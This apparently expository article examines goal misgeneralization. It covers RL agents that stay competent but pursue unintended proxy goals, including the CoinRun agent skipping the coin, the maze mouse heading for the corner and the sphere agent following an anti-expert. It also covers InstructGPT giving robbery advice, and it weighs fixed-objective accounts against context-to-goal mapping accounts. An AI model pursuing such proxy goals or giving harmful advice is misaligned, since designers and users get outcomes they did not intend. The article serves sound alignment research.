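# Goal misgeneralization as a wrong mapping from context to goal

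## Three agents that competently did the wrong thing

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. Most of the evidence comes from small, game-like experiments in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. Three agents from 2021 and 2022 are cited repeatedly. People agree on what these agents did but disagree about what went wrong inside them.

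One of the three agents plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the left of a level and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave the only reward in the game and ended the level. In testing, they put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still jumped the chasms and dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

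The same group trained a maze agent, a mouse whose only reward was a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers moved it to random places, the mouse still went to the top-right corner, even though the cheese was no longer there.

The remaining agent follows a partner. A DeepMind group, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, built a world of coloured spheres that rewards the agent for entering the spheres in the right order and penalizes it for a wrong one. The order changes from task to task, and the agent is never shown it. In training, a scripted expert that knows the order tours the spheres and may vanish at some point, so an agent that watches closely can learn the route. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with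 correct rewards*, replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed it, collecting penalties. Their full paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), uses this agent as its running example, and according to the notes on the *Goal Misgeneralization* videos, the agent did far worse than it would have by acting at random.

The partner-following agent acts in the sphere world, a three-dimensional physical simulation with bumpy ground and obstacles that it has to jump over, crouch under or walk around. Keeping up with a partner over this terrain takes real skill, and the agent kept that skill while its score collapsed. Some accounts mistakenly place the agent in a gridworld, a flat board of tiles on which a piece moves one square at a time, perhaps because the sphere world descends from Goal Cycle, a grid-based game introduced in *Emergent Social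 Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020).

### How such an agent learns

At each moment an agent receives an observation, which for the CoinRun and maze agents is the picture on the screen. Its policy, a neural network in all three agents, turns the observation into an action, such as a jump or a step to the left. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a number that is often zero. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single maze.

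Training consists of a very large number of episodes. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Written out, it searches for a policy π with a high value of

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number slightly below one that makes early reward count for more than late reward, and E is the average over the episodes that training throws up. The designers' wishes enter the calculation only through the rewards.

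The CoinRun and maze agents see the screen but not their score, and they have no memory from one moment to the next. Reward shaped their networks during training, but at test time only the researchers use it, to measure performance. An agent that runs past the coin gets no signal that it has missed anything. The sphere agent's failure is more puzzling because that agent has a memory that lasts through the episode and receives its own reward as an input, so it could in principle have registered the penalties and stopped following.

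The average in the formula depends on which episodes come up and how often, which researchers call the training distribution. CoinRun and the maze game both belong to Procgen, a suite of games from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) in which a program generates a near-endless supply of new levels. Normally, the test levels are new to the agent but of the same kind as the training levels, which shows whether it has learned to play or has only memorised particular layouts. Langosco and colleagues instead tested the agent on a different kind of level. They kept the chasms, enemies and walls as they were but put the coin in places where it had never appeared in training, so the agent was out of distribution.

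A proxy is something that coincides with reward during training but not afterward. The right-hand end of the level was a proxy for the coin, and the top-right corner was one for the cheese. In the sphere world, the proxy was the partner's path, which matched the rewarded order as long as the partner was an expert.

### Losing the aim and losing the skill

Langosco and colleagues informally define goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably "yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the reward the designers chose the intended objective, and the one the agent appears to pursue its behavioral objective. Their formal definition compares how well goal-seeking and goal-free policies explain the agent's path. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives a similar definition with more emphasis on the feedback. In that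 definition, the system competently pursues an undesired goal even though the designers specified the right one.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement-learning agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* defines it for learning systems in general, and one of its examples is a language model, Gopher. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher a few worked examples in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they then gave it expressions with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

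The sphere agent shows why these definitions require competence. When *Goal Misgeneralization* flips the agent's observations vertically but keeps an honest expert as its partner, the agent gets stuck. It scores badly, as it does with the anti-expert, and in both cases it has failed to generalize from its training. But the stuck agent can no longer navigate and isn't pursuing anything, so this is a capability failure. With the anti-expert, the agent navigates well but goes to the wrong spheres, which is goal misgeneralization. The same distinction applies in CoinRun, where falling into a chasm is a capability failure, but an agent that clears every chasm and leaves the coin behind is still competent.

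Langosco and colleagues distinguish incompetent agents from competent agents with the wrong goal because the two pose different dangers. The first cause accidents, whereas the second can use everything they have learned to reach very bad outcomes. The distinction also matters because observers can infer much about an agent's goal only if the agent is competent. When an agent steers around obstacles and keeps ending up at the same sort of place, its path is hard to explain without a goal.

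The definitions leave open what kind of thing an aim is. Langosco and colleagues write "appears to optimize". The later *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the policy as behaving "as if to pursue the proxy goal" once the proxy and true goals diverge. Both phrases describe behaviour, so they apply equally well to a network that represents the corner as a destination and to one that has no such representation and merely produces movements that end in corners.

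### Why correct rewards did not settle the matter

The designers wrote the rewards correctly. CoinRun rewards the agent for reaching the coin, wherever the coin is, and gives no reward for touching a wall. This separates goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent exploits their error.

It can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a flawed reward. InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, would still advise a user on how to rob a grocery store. That looks like a competent system with the wrong goal. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so some of them might have rated the robbery advice highly, in which case the fault would lie in the ratings. The DeepMind researchers' companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, suggests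 asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the case is goal misgeneralization. The three game agents raise no such doubt, because their rewards are short, explicit rules and anyone can check what reward those rules would have given.

A correct reward can still produce a wrong aim. In CoinRun, one policy might head for the coin and another for the right-hand end of the level. The coin lies at the right-hand end in every training level, so both policies can make the same jumps and collect the coin at the same moment. They then receive the same reward at every step and have the same value of J. An algorithm that selects policies only by J therefore cannot distinguish the intended policy from the other.

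The reward rule does distinguish the two policies. If the coin is in the middle of a level, the rule rewards the coin-seeking policy and rewards the other only if it happens to bump into the coin on its way. But the rule can shape the agent only through episodes that occur in training, and none of those had the coin in the middle of a level. The reward rule can therefore be correct for every possible level even though the agent learned from a sample of rewards from one narrow kind of level, which resolves much of the apparent paradox of goal misgeneralization.

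Adding a few levels where the two policies behave differently may not help either. Suppose such levels make up a fraction ε of training, and pursuing the wrong target reduces reward by at most c in each. The proxy-seeking policy's average reward is then at most εc below the optimum. When ε is small, so is this gap, and training that stops at a nearly optimal policy can end with the proxy-seeking one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that training for average reward is susceptible to goal misgeneralization when such levels are rare enough.

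When the rewards fit two goals equally well, researchers attribute which one the agent learns to inductive biases, the tendencies of a given network and training algorithm towards some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce skills that carry over, and a proxy that tracks the reward. They point out that almost any realistic task meets both conditions. Their own training levels varied in nearly everything except the coin's position, so an agent could learn to get through any level without training having settled which goal it would pursue.

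They designed that setup to test whether an agent would learn the wrong goal. The sphere world was not designed as such a test. The DeepMind team wanted an agent that learns from others, and gave it a partner that was always right, so the agent got plenty of practice at following its partner but none at doubting it. "Visit the spheres in the rewarded order" and "go where the partner goes" therefore earn the same reward while the partner is in view, and after it vanishes, repeating its route still earns the same.

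### One wrong aim, or a wrong way of finding it

The tie explains why training could not single out the designers' aim, but not what the agents learned instead. Langosco and colleagues mostly describe the CoinRun agent as having learned to "move right" instead of to get the coin. But in their introduction, they also suggest that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" when it lies elsewhere. Under that different diagnosis, the agent would still be trying to get the coin but would fail to perceive it correctly.

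No fixed route would have worked for the sphere agent, because the right order changes with every task. It had to learn some way of using what it observes to decide where to go next, and it learned to follow its partner. This can be described as a single unchanging goal, to follow the partner, or as a rule for working out which sphere to visit. The rule gave the right answer throughout training but failed as soon as the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order.

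The maze has the same ambiguity. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner. They observed it in thousands of mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and it went to the corner in some and to the cheese in others. "It wants the corner" is therefore at best an incomplete description, although an agent with one constant goal that gives some weight to both the corner and the cheese might behave the same way.

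The choice of description matters more because neither one yet lets people predict what a trained agent will do in a new setting. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins by noting that the field still lacks a predictive understanding of how these behaviours arise. Predictions require some view of what the agent carries into a new setting, including whether each of these agents learned one wrong goal or a wrong rule for working out its goal.

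## The case for one fixed wrong objective

On the standard account, each agent learned one wrong goal and pursues it in every setting. Langosco and colleagues write R for the reward function the designers chose and R′ for the different one the agent seems to maximise in the new environment. For the maze agent, R′ would reward reaching the top-right corner, and for the CoinRun agent, it would reward reaching the right-hand end of the level.

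Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, turned this into a pair of conditions. Let π be the agent's policy, and let πᴿ be a policy that maximises R. The agent misgeneralizes if there is some R′ such that

on the training levels, π ≈ πᴿ′ ≈ πᴿ;

on the new levels, π ≈ πᴿ′, but π is unlike πᴿ.

The same R′ appears in both lines because the fixed-objective reading claims that a single function fits the agent's behaviour in both training and testing. That is a stronger claim than saying a different function fits each, which would be easy to show.

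Other definitions make weaker or stronger assumptions about the agent's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* defines behaviour as consistent with a goal in a particular setting if an observer can view it as doing that task well there. Behaviour may be consistent with several goals at once, and the system need not represent any of them. Because this definition ties goals to settings, an agent could pursue a different wrong goal in each of ten new settings and meet the definition in all of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* instead starts from a single proxy reward function and uses it to classify levels. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is "distinguishing" if some proxy-optimal policy performs badly on the true goal, as is usually the case when the cheese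 is elsewhere.

### Telling an agent from a device

Saying that something "appears to optimize" a reward means little without a test, since even a falling stone appears to want to reach the ground. Langosco's group borrowed a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from its physical workings and predicting it from the beliefs and desires it would have if it were rational. Physics gives the better prediction for the stone, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain the parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

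Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by the function it optimises. Their test compares how well the two kinds of description explain a trajectory τ, the record of what the system observed and did.

Suppose first that the system is an agent with objective R. Agents make mistakes, so R does not dictate one path. It gives every path a probability, p_agt(τ | R), which is high for paths that serve R well. Since the observer doesn't know R, the calculation averages over all the candidates, weighting each by its prior plausibility η_agt(R):

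p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over objectives R.

This is the agent mixture. The device mixture has the same form, with rules d in place of objectives:

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over rules d.

Here p_dev(τ | d) is the chance that a system following rule d would produce the path. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as

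p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

In the formal definition of Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization when its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ), on average, over the paths it takes in the new environment. The observer can then ask which objective the agent has:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

An objective has a high posterior probability if it was plausible to begin with and makes the observed path likely. This posterior is the formal counterpart of R′.

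In the original experiments, Orseau's group used a small grid with four coloured balloons, so there were only four candidate goals. A device needed a fixed move for each of 24 combinations of its last move and the cell in front of it, which allows 4²⁴ rules, more than 10¹⁴. When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was roughly 900 times as likely under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than a hundred million times as likely under the device mixture as under the agent mixture.

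In one trajectory from Orseau and colleagues, the system headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. They scored each description of the system by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the path, so lower is better. The device description scored 64.5. An agent with one constant goal scored 92.1, because half of the journey looked like a mistake. When they allowed the goal to switch along the way, the agent's score fell to 30.3. Langosco's group left out goal switching, so in their version a system that changes its goal partway may not count as an agent.

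Across trajectories, however, their definition is more permissive than the prose around it, because the posterior over objectives depends on one trajectory at a time. A mouse that runs to the corner in one maze and to the cheese in the next could pass as an agent in both, with a different objective each time. So the formula can show that a policy is goal-directed, but not that its goal stays the same from maze to maze, which is an extra assumption in the standard account.

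### The gridworld check

Langosco's group tried the definition on a 20-by-20 gridworld, with Orseau, by then a co-author, running the computation. They scripted four kinds of path rather than training a network, and checked whether the test sorted the paths correctly.

| Scripted policy | Cost as agent | Cost as device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
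| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Start and goal moved, policy finds the goal (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The figures are again negative log-probabilities. For the misgeneralizing policy the gap is 15.9, so the agent mixture makes its paths about eight million times as likely as the device mixture does. The capability failure imitates a policy that has memorised one route. It moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses that route, which it then follows. The device mixture barely explains this behaviour either, because its figure of about 69 is the same as for guessing among four moves 50 times (50 × ln 4). The 0.0674 therefore reflects how poorly the agent mixture explains the behaviour more than how well the device mixture does.

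The check shows that the formula can distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from losing skill when the paths are clean examples of each. The misgeneralizing and robust policies both correctly score 0.9999 and differ only in test reward. But the misgeneralizing policy was scripted to always take the shortest path to one fixed square, so its goal was constant by construction. The group did not compute the mixtures for the CoinRun or maze networks. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes a similar point about Orseau and colleagues, who tested their method only in small gridworlds.

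Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable. In the gridworld, the candidates were "reach this square" for each accessible square, plus "reach the marked goal, wherever it is", all with equal weight. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the tall wall" are both candidates, but it is unclear what else belongs on the list or how much weight each should get. One faithful way to obtain p_agt(τ | R) would be to train a network on each candidate R and record what it does, but the group calls this intractable in practice. One of their training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so even 400 candidates would take 12,000 hours. They add that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into the division between agents and devices.

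In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) identify another gap in the definition, which they call "semi-formal" because it never specifies what counts as low reward. This hardly matters for a mouse that never reaches the cheese, but if the mouse reaches it in some mazes and not in others, the verdict depends on the observer's threshold for low reward.

Later measures have not removed the practical difficulty. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) drops the device mixture and measures how much better a utility function predicts a system's choices than random guessing would. In the simplest example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. It scores 0.69 if it always goes to the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random. This gives a degree of goal-directedness instead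 of a yes-or-no answer, but MacDermott, Fox and colleagues expect that the calculation may also be intractable in high-dimensional settings.

### Why a single objective is attractive

Most people who use the standard account never compute a mixture. One merit of their informal version is that it needs few parameters. "Reach the top-right corner" specifies one place, whereas a full description of the maze network would include 3.5 million weights.

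It also makes falsifiable predictions. Given R′ and a new maze, an observer can work out where the agent should go before it moves. Langosco's group ran a similar test in CoinRun to distinguish "move right" from "go to the wall". They made the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 runs in which it got that far. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports that even when agents choose between unfamiliar objects, a single score per object correctly predicts which of two the agent reaches more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

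Watching where the agent goes is also enough to infer its objective, which is a considerable advantage when the network's internals are hard to interpret. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues considered such behavioural methods more tractable than studying the internals, though they thought the latter might identify goals in a way that holds up better when the setting changes.

### Wanting the cheese and the corner at once

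The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes went to the cheese, so reaching the corner was not its only objective. But a fixed objective can be more complex than that. Langosco and colleagues describe a mixed objective in another game, Keys and Chests, where the agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. They trained an agent where chests outnumbered keys and tested it where keys outnumbered chests. It went out of its way to collect surplus keys, and they summarise its objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests".

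A composite objective makes this precise: it is one unchanging objective that gives weight to several things. Suppose the maze agent values the cheese at 10, which is the game's actual reward for it, and the top-right corner at 6, a figure chosen only for illustration. Each step of delay multiplies a payoff by 0.9, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either place. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. At the decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide, let the cheese be c steps away and the corner k steps away. The agent goes for the cheese if

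10 × 0.9ᶜ > 6 × 0.9ᵏ.

Dividing both sides by 10 × 0.9ᵏ leaves 0.9ᶜ⁻ᵏ > 0.6, and taking logarithms gives

c − k < ln(10/6) / −ln(0.9) ≈ 4.85.

Steps are whole numbers, so the agent takes the cheese when it is at most 4 steps farther away than the corner. If the corner is 10 steps away, it is worth 6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 2.09. The agent then fetches cheese that is 14 steps away, which is worth 2.29, but goes to the corner when the cheese is 15 steps away and worth 2.06. Someone who saw only these two runs might conclude that the agent wanted cheese in one maze and the corner in the other, even though its objective was the same in both.

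Training could easily leave such an objective in place, because any positive weights lead the agent along the same path when the cheese is in the corner.

The particular numbers are less certain than the form of the objective. Langosco's group trained with a discount of 0.999 per step. With weights of 10 and 6, that discount would raise the threshold to about 510 steps, more than a maze on a 25-by-25 grid has room for, so the agent would always choose the cheese. Keeping the threshold at 4.85 steps would require a corner weight of about 9.95. The agent's choices at the decision square show only the threshold, so they can't distinguish a high weight on the corner from a lower weight combined with steeper discounting.

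The prediction also depends on when the episode ends. In the actual game, only reaching the cheese ends the episode, so an agent could touch the corner, collect its reward of 6 and come back for the cheese. An agent 10 steps from the corner would then go straight to the cheese only if the cheese were at most 3 steps farther away than the corner, and an agent 5 steps from the corner would do so only if the cheese were no farther away than the corner. A defender of the composite objective has to settle such details before the account yields a definite prediction.

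It also makes the test from the gridworld harder to run. Every candidate there rewarded a single place. A 20-by-20 grid has up to 400 squares but up to 79,800 pairs of squares, and each square in a pair would also need a weight.

Still, the composite objective rules out some patterns of behavior. A longer path to the cheese should never make the agent more inclined to fetch it. In the simple version, adding the same number of steps to both paths should not change the agent's choice. The most useful prediction is that straight-line distance should not matter when path lengths are held equal. Cheese just behind a wall may be two squares away in a straight line but thirty steps away on foot, and only the thirty steps should affect an agent that weighs discounted payoffs. Allowing for random errors would make the sharp threshold gradual, but it would not give straight-line distance a role. Yet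 Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance does help to predict the agent's choice after controlling for path length.

A defender could reply by adding a third term, such as a small reward at every step for being close to the cheese in straight-line distance, and the result would still be one fixed function. But defenders can always add another term to fit the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every policy maximises some peculiar utility function that "overfits" to its behaviour, and that a measure of goal-directedness has to exclude such functions or penalise their complexity. R′ needs a similar restriction, because unless its defenders say in advance which features it may reward, no path through any maze could count against it.

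## The case for a wrong mapping from context to goal

On the rival account, the agent can pursue several goals, and training gave it a rule for choosing among them. The rule picks the right goal in the settings that training covered and a wrong one in some new settings. Each goal can then be as simple as "reach this square", because the rule contains the complications that a single R′ would otherwise have to include.

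### Contexts, goals and the rule between them

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is a Markov decision process. It lists the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended the model to whole families of tasks. Their motivating case was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, gender, device and location. These variables stay the same throughout a visit but affect everything that happens in it. Hallak and colleagues call them the context, c, and use a function M to give each context its own decision process:

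M(c) = (S, A, pᶜ, rᶜ, π₀ᶜ).

Every context has the same states S and actions A, but the transition probabilities pᶜ, the rewards rᶜ and the distribution of starting states π₀ᶜ can differ between contexts.

In the maze game, c is the layout of the walls and the position of the cheese, S is the set of squares the mouse can stand on, and rᶜ gives a reward of 10 for reaching the square with the cheese. The designers wrote one rule, which produces a different rᶜ whenever the cheese moves. Langosco and colleagues remark that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of the environment's dynamics, and its goals to its understanding of the reward function. In this notation, the maze agent generalised pᶜ correctly to new mazes but generalised rᶜ wrongly. Hallak and colleagues write that when the agent can observe the context, "the problem reduces to correctly generalizing the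 model from the context". They then turn to hidden contexts, but the phrase describes the maze agent's failure well.

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) provides the other piece of mathematics. An ordinary value function V(s) gives the discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onwards. The paper adds a goal g as a second input, so V(s, g) is the value of s to an agent pursuing g. In the simplest case, every goal is a state, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ, a square d steps from the goal has a value of γᵈ. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest V(s, g) will therefore take the shortest path to g, and changing g sends the same agent somewhere else. A policy that takes a goal as an input is called goal-conditioned.

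Skill at reaching goals can extend to goals that never came up in training. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on the correct values for goals in three rooms of a four-room gridworld, and following its value estimates also led to goals in the fourth room. But they set aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from".

A rule that takes a context and returns a goal would fill that gap. Call such a rule a binding, b. An agent with binding b follows

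π(a | s, b(c)),

which is the goal-conditioned policy for whatever goal b returns. If b* is the binding that the designers intended, then goal misgeneralization on the binding reading means that

b(c) = b*(c) for every training context c;

b(c) ≠ b*(c) for some new contexts c,

while the policy remains good at reaching the goal it receives. Training cannot separate b from b*, because both earn the same reward in every context that training contains.

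A capability failure, by contrast, is a fault in π. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes nearly the same division, matching the two kinds of failure to "the competence of implementing targets and the validity of targets". The division is less clear in the agents it discusses, which propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Judging whether a target is reachable requires some of the knowledge needed to reach it, so a capability failure can leave the agent with a bad target.

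### The three agents in these terms

| Agent | Context | Intended binding | Learned binding | Fixed-objective description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Level layout and coin position | The coin's position | The right-hand end in every level | Get to the right-hand end |
| Maze | Wall layout and cheese position | The cheese's square | The cheese's square in some mazes, the top-right corner in others | Get to the corner, or value cheese and corner at fixed weights |
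| Spheres | The partner's path and the agent's own rewards so far | The next sphere in the rewarded order | The next sphere on the partner's path | Follow the partner |

In the table, the CoinRun agent's binding ignores its input, but the maze agent's binding can't be that simple. Mini and colleagues mainly studied a network trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 block of squares, so a mouse that always ran to the same square would often have missed it. The network must have learned to use the cheese's position at least within that block, but how it responds to cheese outside the block is an open question.

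In the sphere world, the rewarded order is a hidden context, the case that Hallak and colleagues mostly study. They point out that an agent will inevitably lose some reward until it works out which context it is in. Their method explores first, classifies the context and then exploits it. An expert partner spares the sphere agent most of that exploration. *Goal Misgeneralization* also describes how a well-behaved agent would respond to the anti-expert. It would follow at first, receive a penalty on entering a wrong sphere, and then explore to find the order itself. Such an agent would choose a target using both the partner's path and its own rewards, whereas the trained agent seems to use only the path.

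"Follow the partner" is also slightly inaccurate as a statement of the fixed objective, because the agent keeps to the route after the partner has gone. "Visit the spheres in the order the partner showed" is more accurate. But that is already a rule for working out targets from an observation, so for this agent, having a fixed objective is almost the same as having a mapping from context to goal.

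### Earlier versions of the idea

Mini and colleagues come closest to stating the binding reading as a general claim. They describe their maze network as pursuing "multiple context-dependent goals" and suggest that this may be a good way to understand policy networks in general. Part of their argument is that a few features of a maze help predict whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, which they take as a sign that the goal depends on context rather than chance. This is a good argument against random choice but a weak one against a composite objective, because an agent with fixed weights on cheese and corner would also choose predictably.

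*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) describes a similar idea. In explicit conditioning, the agent receives its goal as an input, whereas in implicit conditioning, subtle features of the environment determine which goal it pursues, even though nobody designed them to. This is very close to a learned binding. But the paper also reports that its agents' choice of goal was "often inexplicable". This is a serious problem for the account, because saying that an agent has a binding predicts almost nothing if nobody can say which features b responds to.

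*Goal Misgeneralization* contains a weaker version of this idea. It distinguishes the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective they use to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. The paper adds in parentheses that its definition makes goals depend on the environment, "and so there is no unique revealed objective". This means that different descriptions may fit the same system in different environments, but it does not imply that the agent contains a rule for selecting among goals.

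The same paper gives a more suggestive hypothetical example. An AI assistant learns to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually meets friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic begins, it keeps booking restaurants even though it knows she would prefer video calls. More generally, a system's goals in a new setting may depend in undesired ways on features that never varied in training. In terms of bindings, training does not select for a b that responds correctly to a variable that always had the same value. But a fixed wrong objective, "book restaurants", would also explain the assistant's behaviour, so the example illustrates the binding reading without supporting it over a fixed objective.

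### Folding the binding into the reward

Suppose an agent does have a binding that returns the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. A defender of fixed objectives can write

R(c, s) = 1 if s = b(c), and 0 otherwise.

This is a single function, and the agent maximises it in every maze. The same construction works for any binding of context to goal. Rewards of this form are not unusual. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) uses a reward r(s, a, m) that depends on the state, the action and a context variable m, which in a navigation task could stand for the position of the goal.

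Conversely, if a "goal" can be any reward function, an agent with the fixed objective R′ can be described as having a binding that returns R′ in every context. Without further restrictions, the two readings describe exactly the same agents, so no experiment could distinguish them.

Keeping the context out of the reward is one way to restrict the fixed-objective reading. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this formally by defining a goal as a function of states and actions only, although its policies receive both the level and the current state. Suppose the state records the mouse's square and whether it has eaten the cheese. A goal can then reward eating the cheese, standing in the corner or both, but the rewards must be the same in every maze. This rules out a goal that rewards only the cheese in one maze and only the corner in another.

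This blocks the folding trick as long as the state stays that small. But the mathematics allows a larger state, and anyone who adds the wall layout to the state can fold the binding back in.

Hallak and colleagues give a more practical reason to keep context separate from the state. Context never changes within an episode, so including it in the state creates groups of states with no transitions between them. On a 25-by-25 grid, there are up to 625 squares for the mouse and 625 for the cheese, for a total of up to 390,625 combined states. The mouse can move among the 625 states that share a cheese position but can never reach another group. Hallak and colleagues object that including context in the state "reduces the generalizing power of the model", since the larger model no longer uses what the groups have in common.

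They were concerned with learning how an environment works, but an observer describing an agent has the same problem. If the observer tabulates R(c, s) for every maze so far, the table fits those mazes but gives no prediction for the next one. To fill in the next entry, the observer needs b, the rule that generated the table.

Bindings deserve the same suspicion. With two goals and 5,000 mazes, there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible lookup tables from mazes to goals, so whichever goal the agent chooses in each maze, one of the tables will match its choices perfectly. A binding explains those choices only if it is much simpler than a list of them. An example is the rule "go to the cheese if it is within five squares, and otherwise to the corner".

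### One goal or many squares

How many goals an agent has depends partly on how the observer describes them. If goals are squares in the maze, a mouse that reliably finds the cheese has a different goal in almost every maze, while a faulty mouse that always runs to the corner has just one. So only the successful mouse's mapping from context to goal varies. If "the cheese" counts as a goal, the successful mouse also has a single constant goal.

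The gridworld check by Langosco and colleagues combined the two levels of description, because its candidate objectives included both the marked goal and the individual squares. Including the marked goal meant that the robust policy could have the same objective on every run. With only the squares as candidates, the policy would have needed a new objective each time the goal moved.

Schaul and colleagues allow goals to be single states, sets of states, continuous regions or arbitrary pseudo-reward functions. Much of the dispute depends on which of these counts as a goal. If goals are individual maze squares, nearly every useful agent has context-dependent goals, and the case for a context-to-goal mapping is too easy to make. If goals can be arbitrary reward functions, some single fixed objective will always fit the agent's behavior. The question is meaningful when the observer first picks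 a short list of goals, such as the cheese and the top-right corner, and then checks whether the agent's choice between them varies in a way that fixed weights on those goals cannot explain.

A binding that always returns the corner is a fixed objective. Similarly, Schaul and colleagues note that their system reduces to a conventional value function when there is only one goal. Because the binding reading includes the fixed-objective reading as a special case, it can always fit the same data at least as well, so a better fit to past behaviour is not enough to support it. An agent that always heads for the same place doesn't support it either. For CoinRun, the binding reading would be useful only if the coin, or something else in the level, affected where the agent went.

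An agent that visibly changes targets may still be pursuing a single goal. In Keys and Chests, an agent with exactly the objective the designers intended would look for a key when it had none and for a chest once it had a key. Its immediate target would depend on the context, but only because keys are a means to opening chests. A mapping from context to goal requires the end the agent pursues to change with context, and a record of its movements may not show whether a target is a means or an end.

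### What evidence could separate the readings

The most direct way to compare the two readings is to fit both to the agent's behaviour in some contexts, with about the same number of free parameters, and see which better predicts its behaviour in others. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, provides a precedent. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) infer a mapping from contexts to rewards by observing an expert, then test whether it holds in contexts they did not use to infer it. One application is sepsis treatment, where the best decision may depend on a patient's age and weight.

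In their linear model, the reward for state s in context c is

R(c, s) = cᵀWφ(s).

Here c is a list of d context features, φ(s) is a list of k state features, and W is a d × k table of numbers. Each entry in W is the contribution of one context feature to the weight on one state feature. Belogolovsky and colleagues assume in their theory that the entries of c are non-negative and add up to 1. So if every row of W is the same list of weights w, cᵀW equals w and the reward function is the same in every context. A fixed objective is this special case, and specifying it takes k numbers instead of dk.

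Suppose the state features are "at the cheese" and "in the corner" and there are three types of maze. A fixed objective has two weights, and a context-dependent one has six. The six weights will fit the observed mazes at least as well as the two because there are more of them. They support the binding reading only if they also better predict the mouse's choices in mazes not used for fitting.

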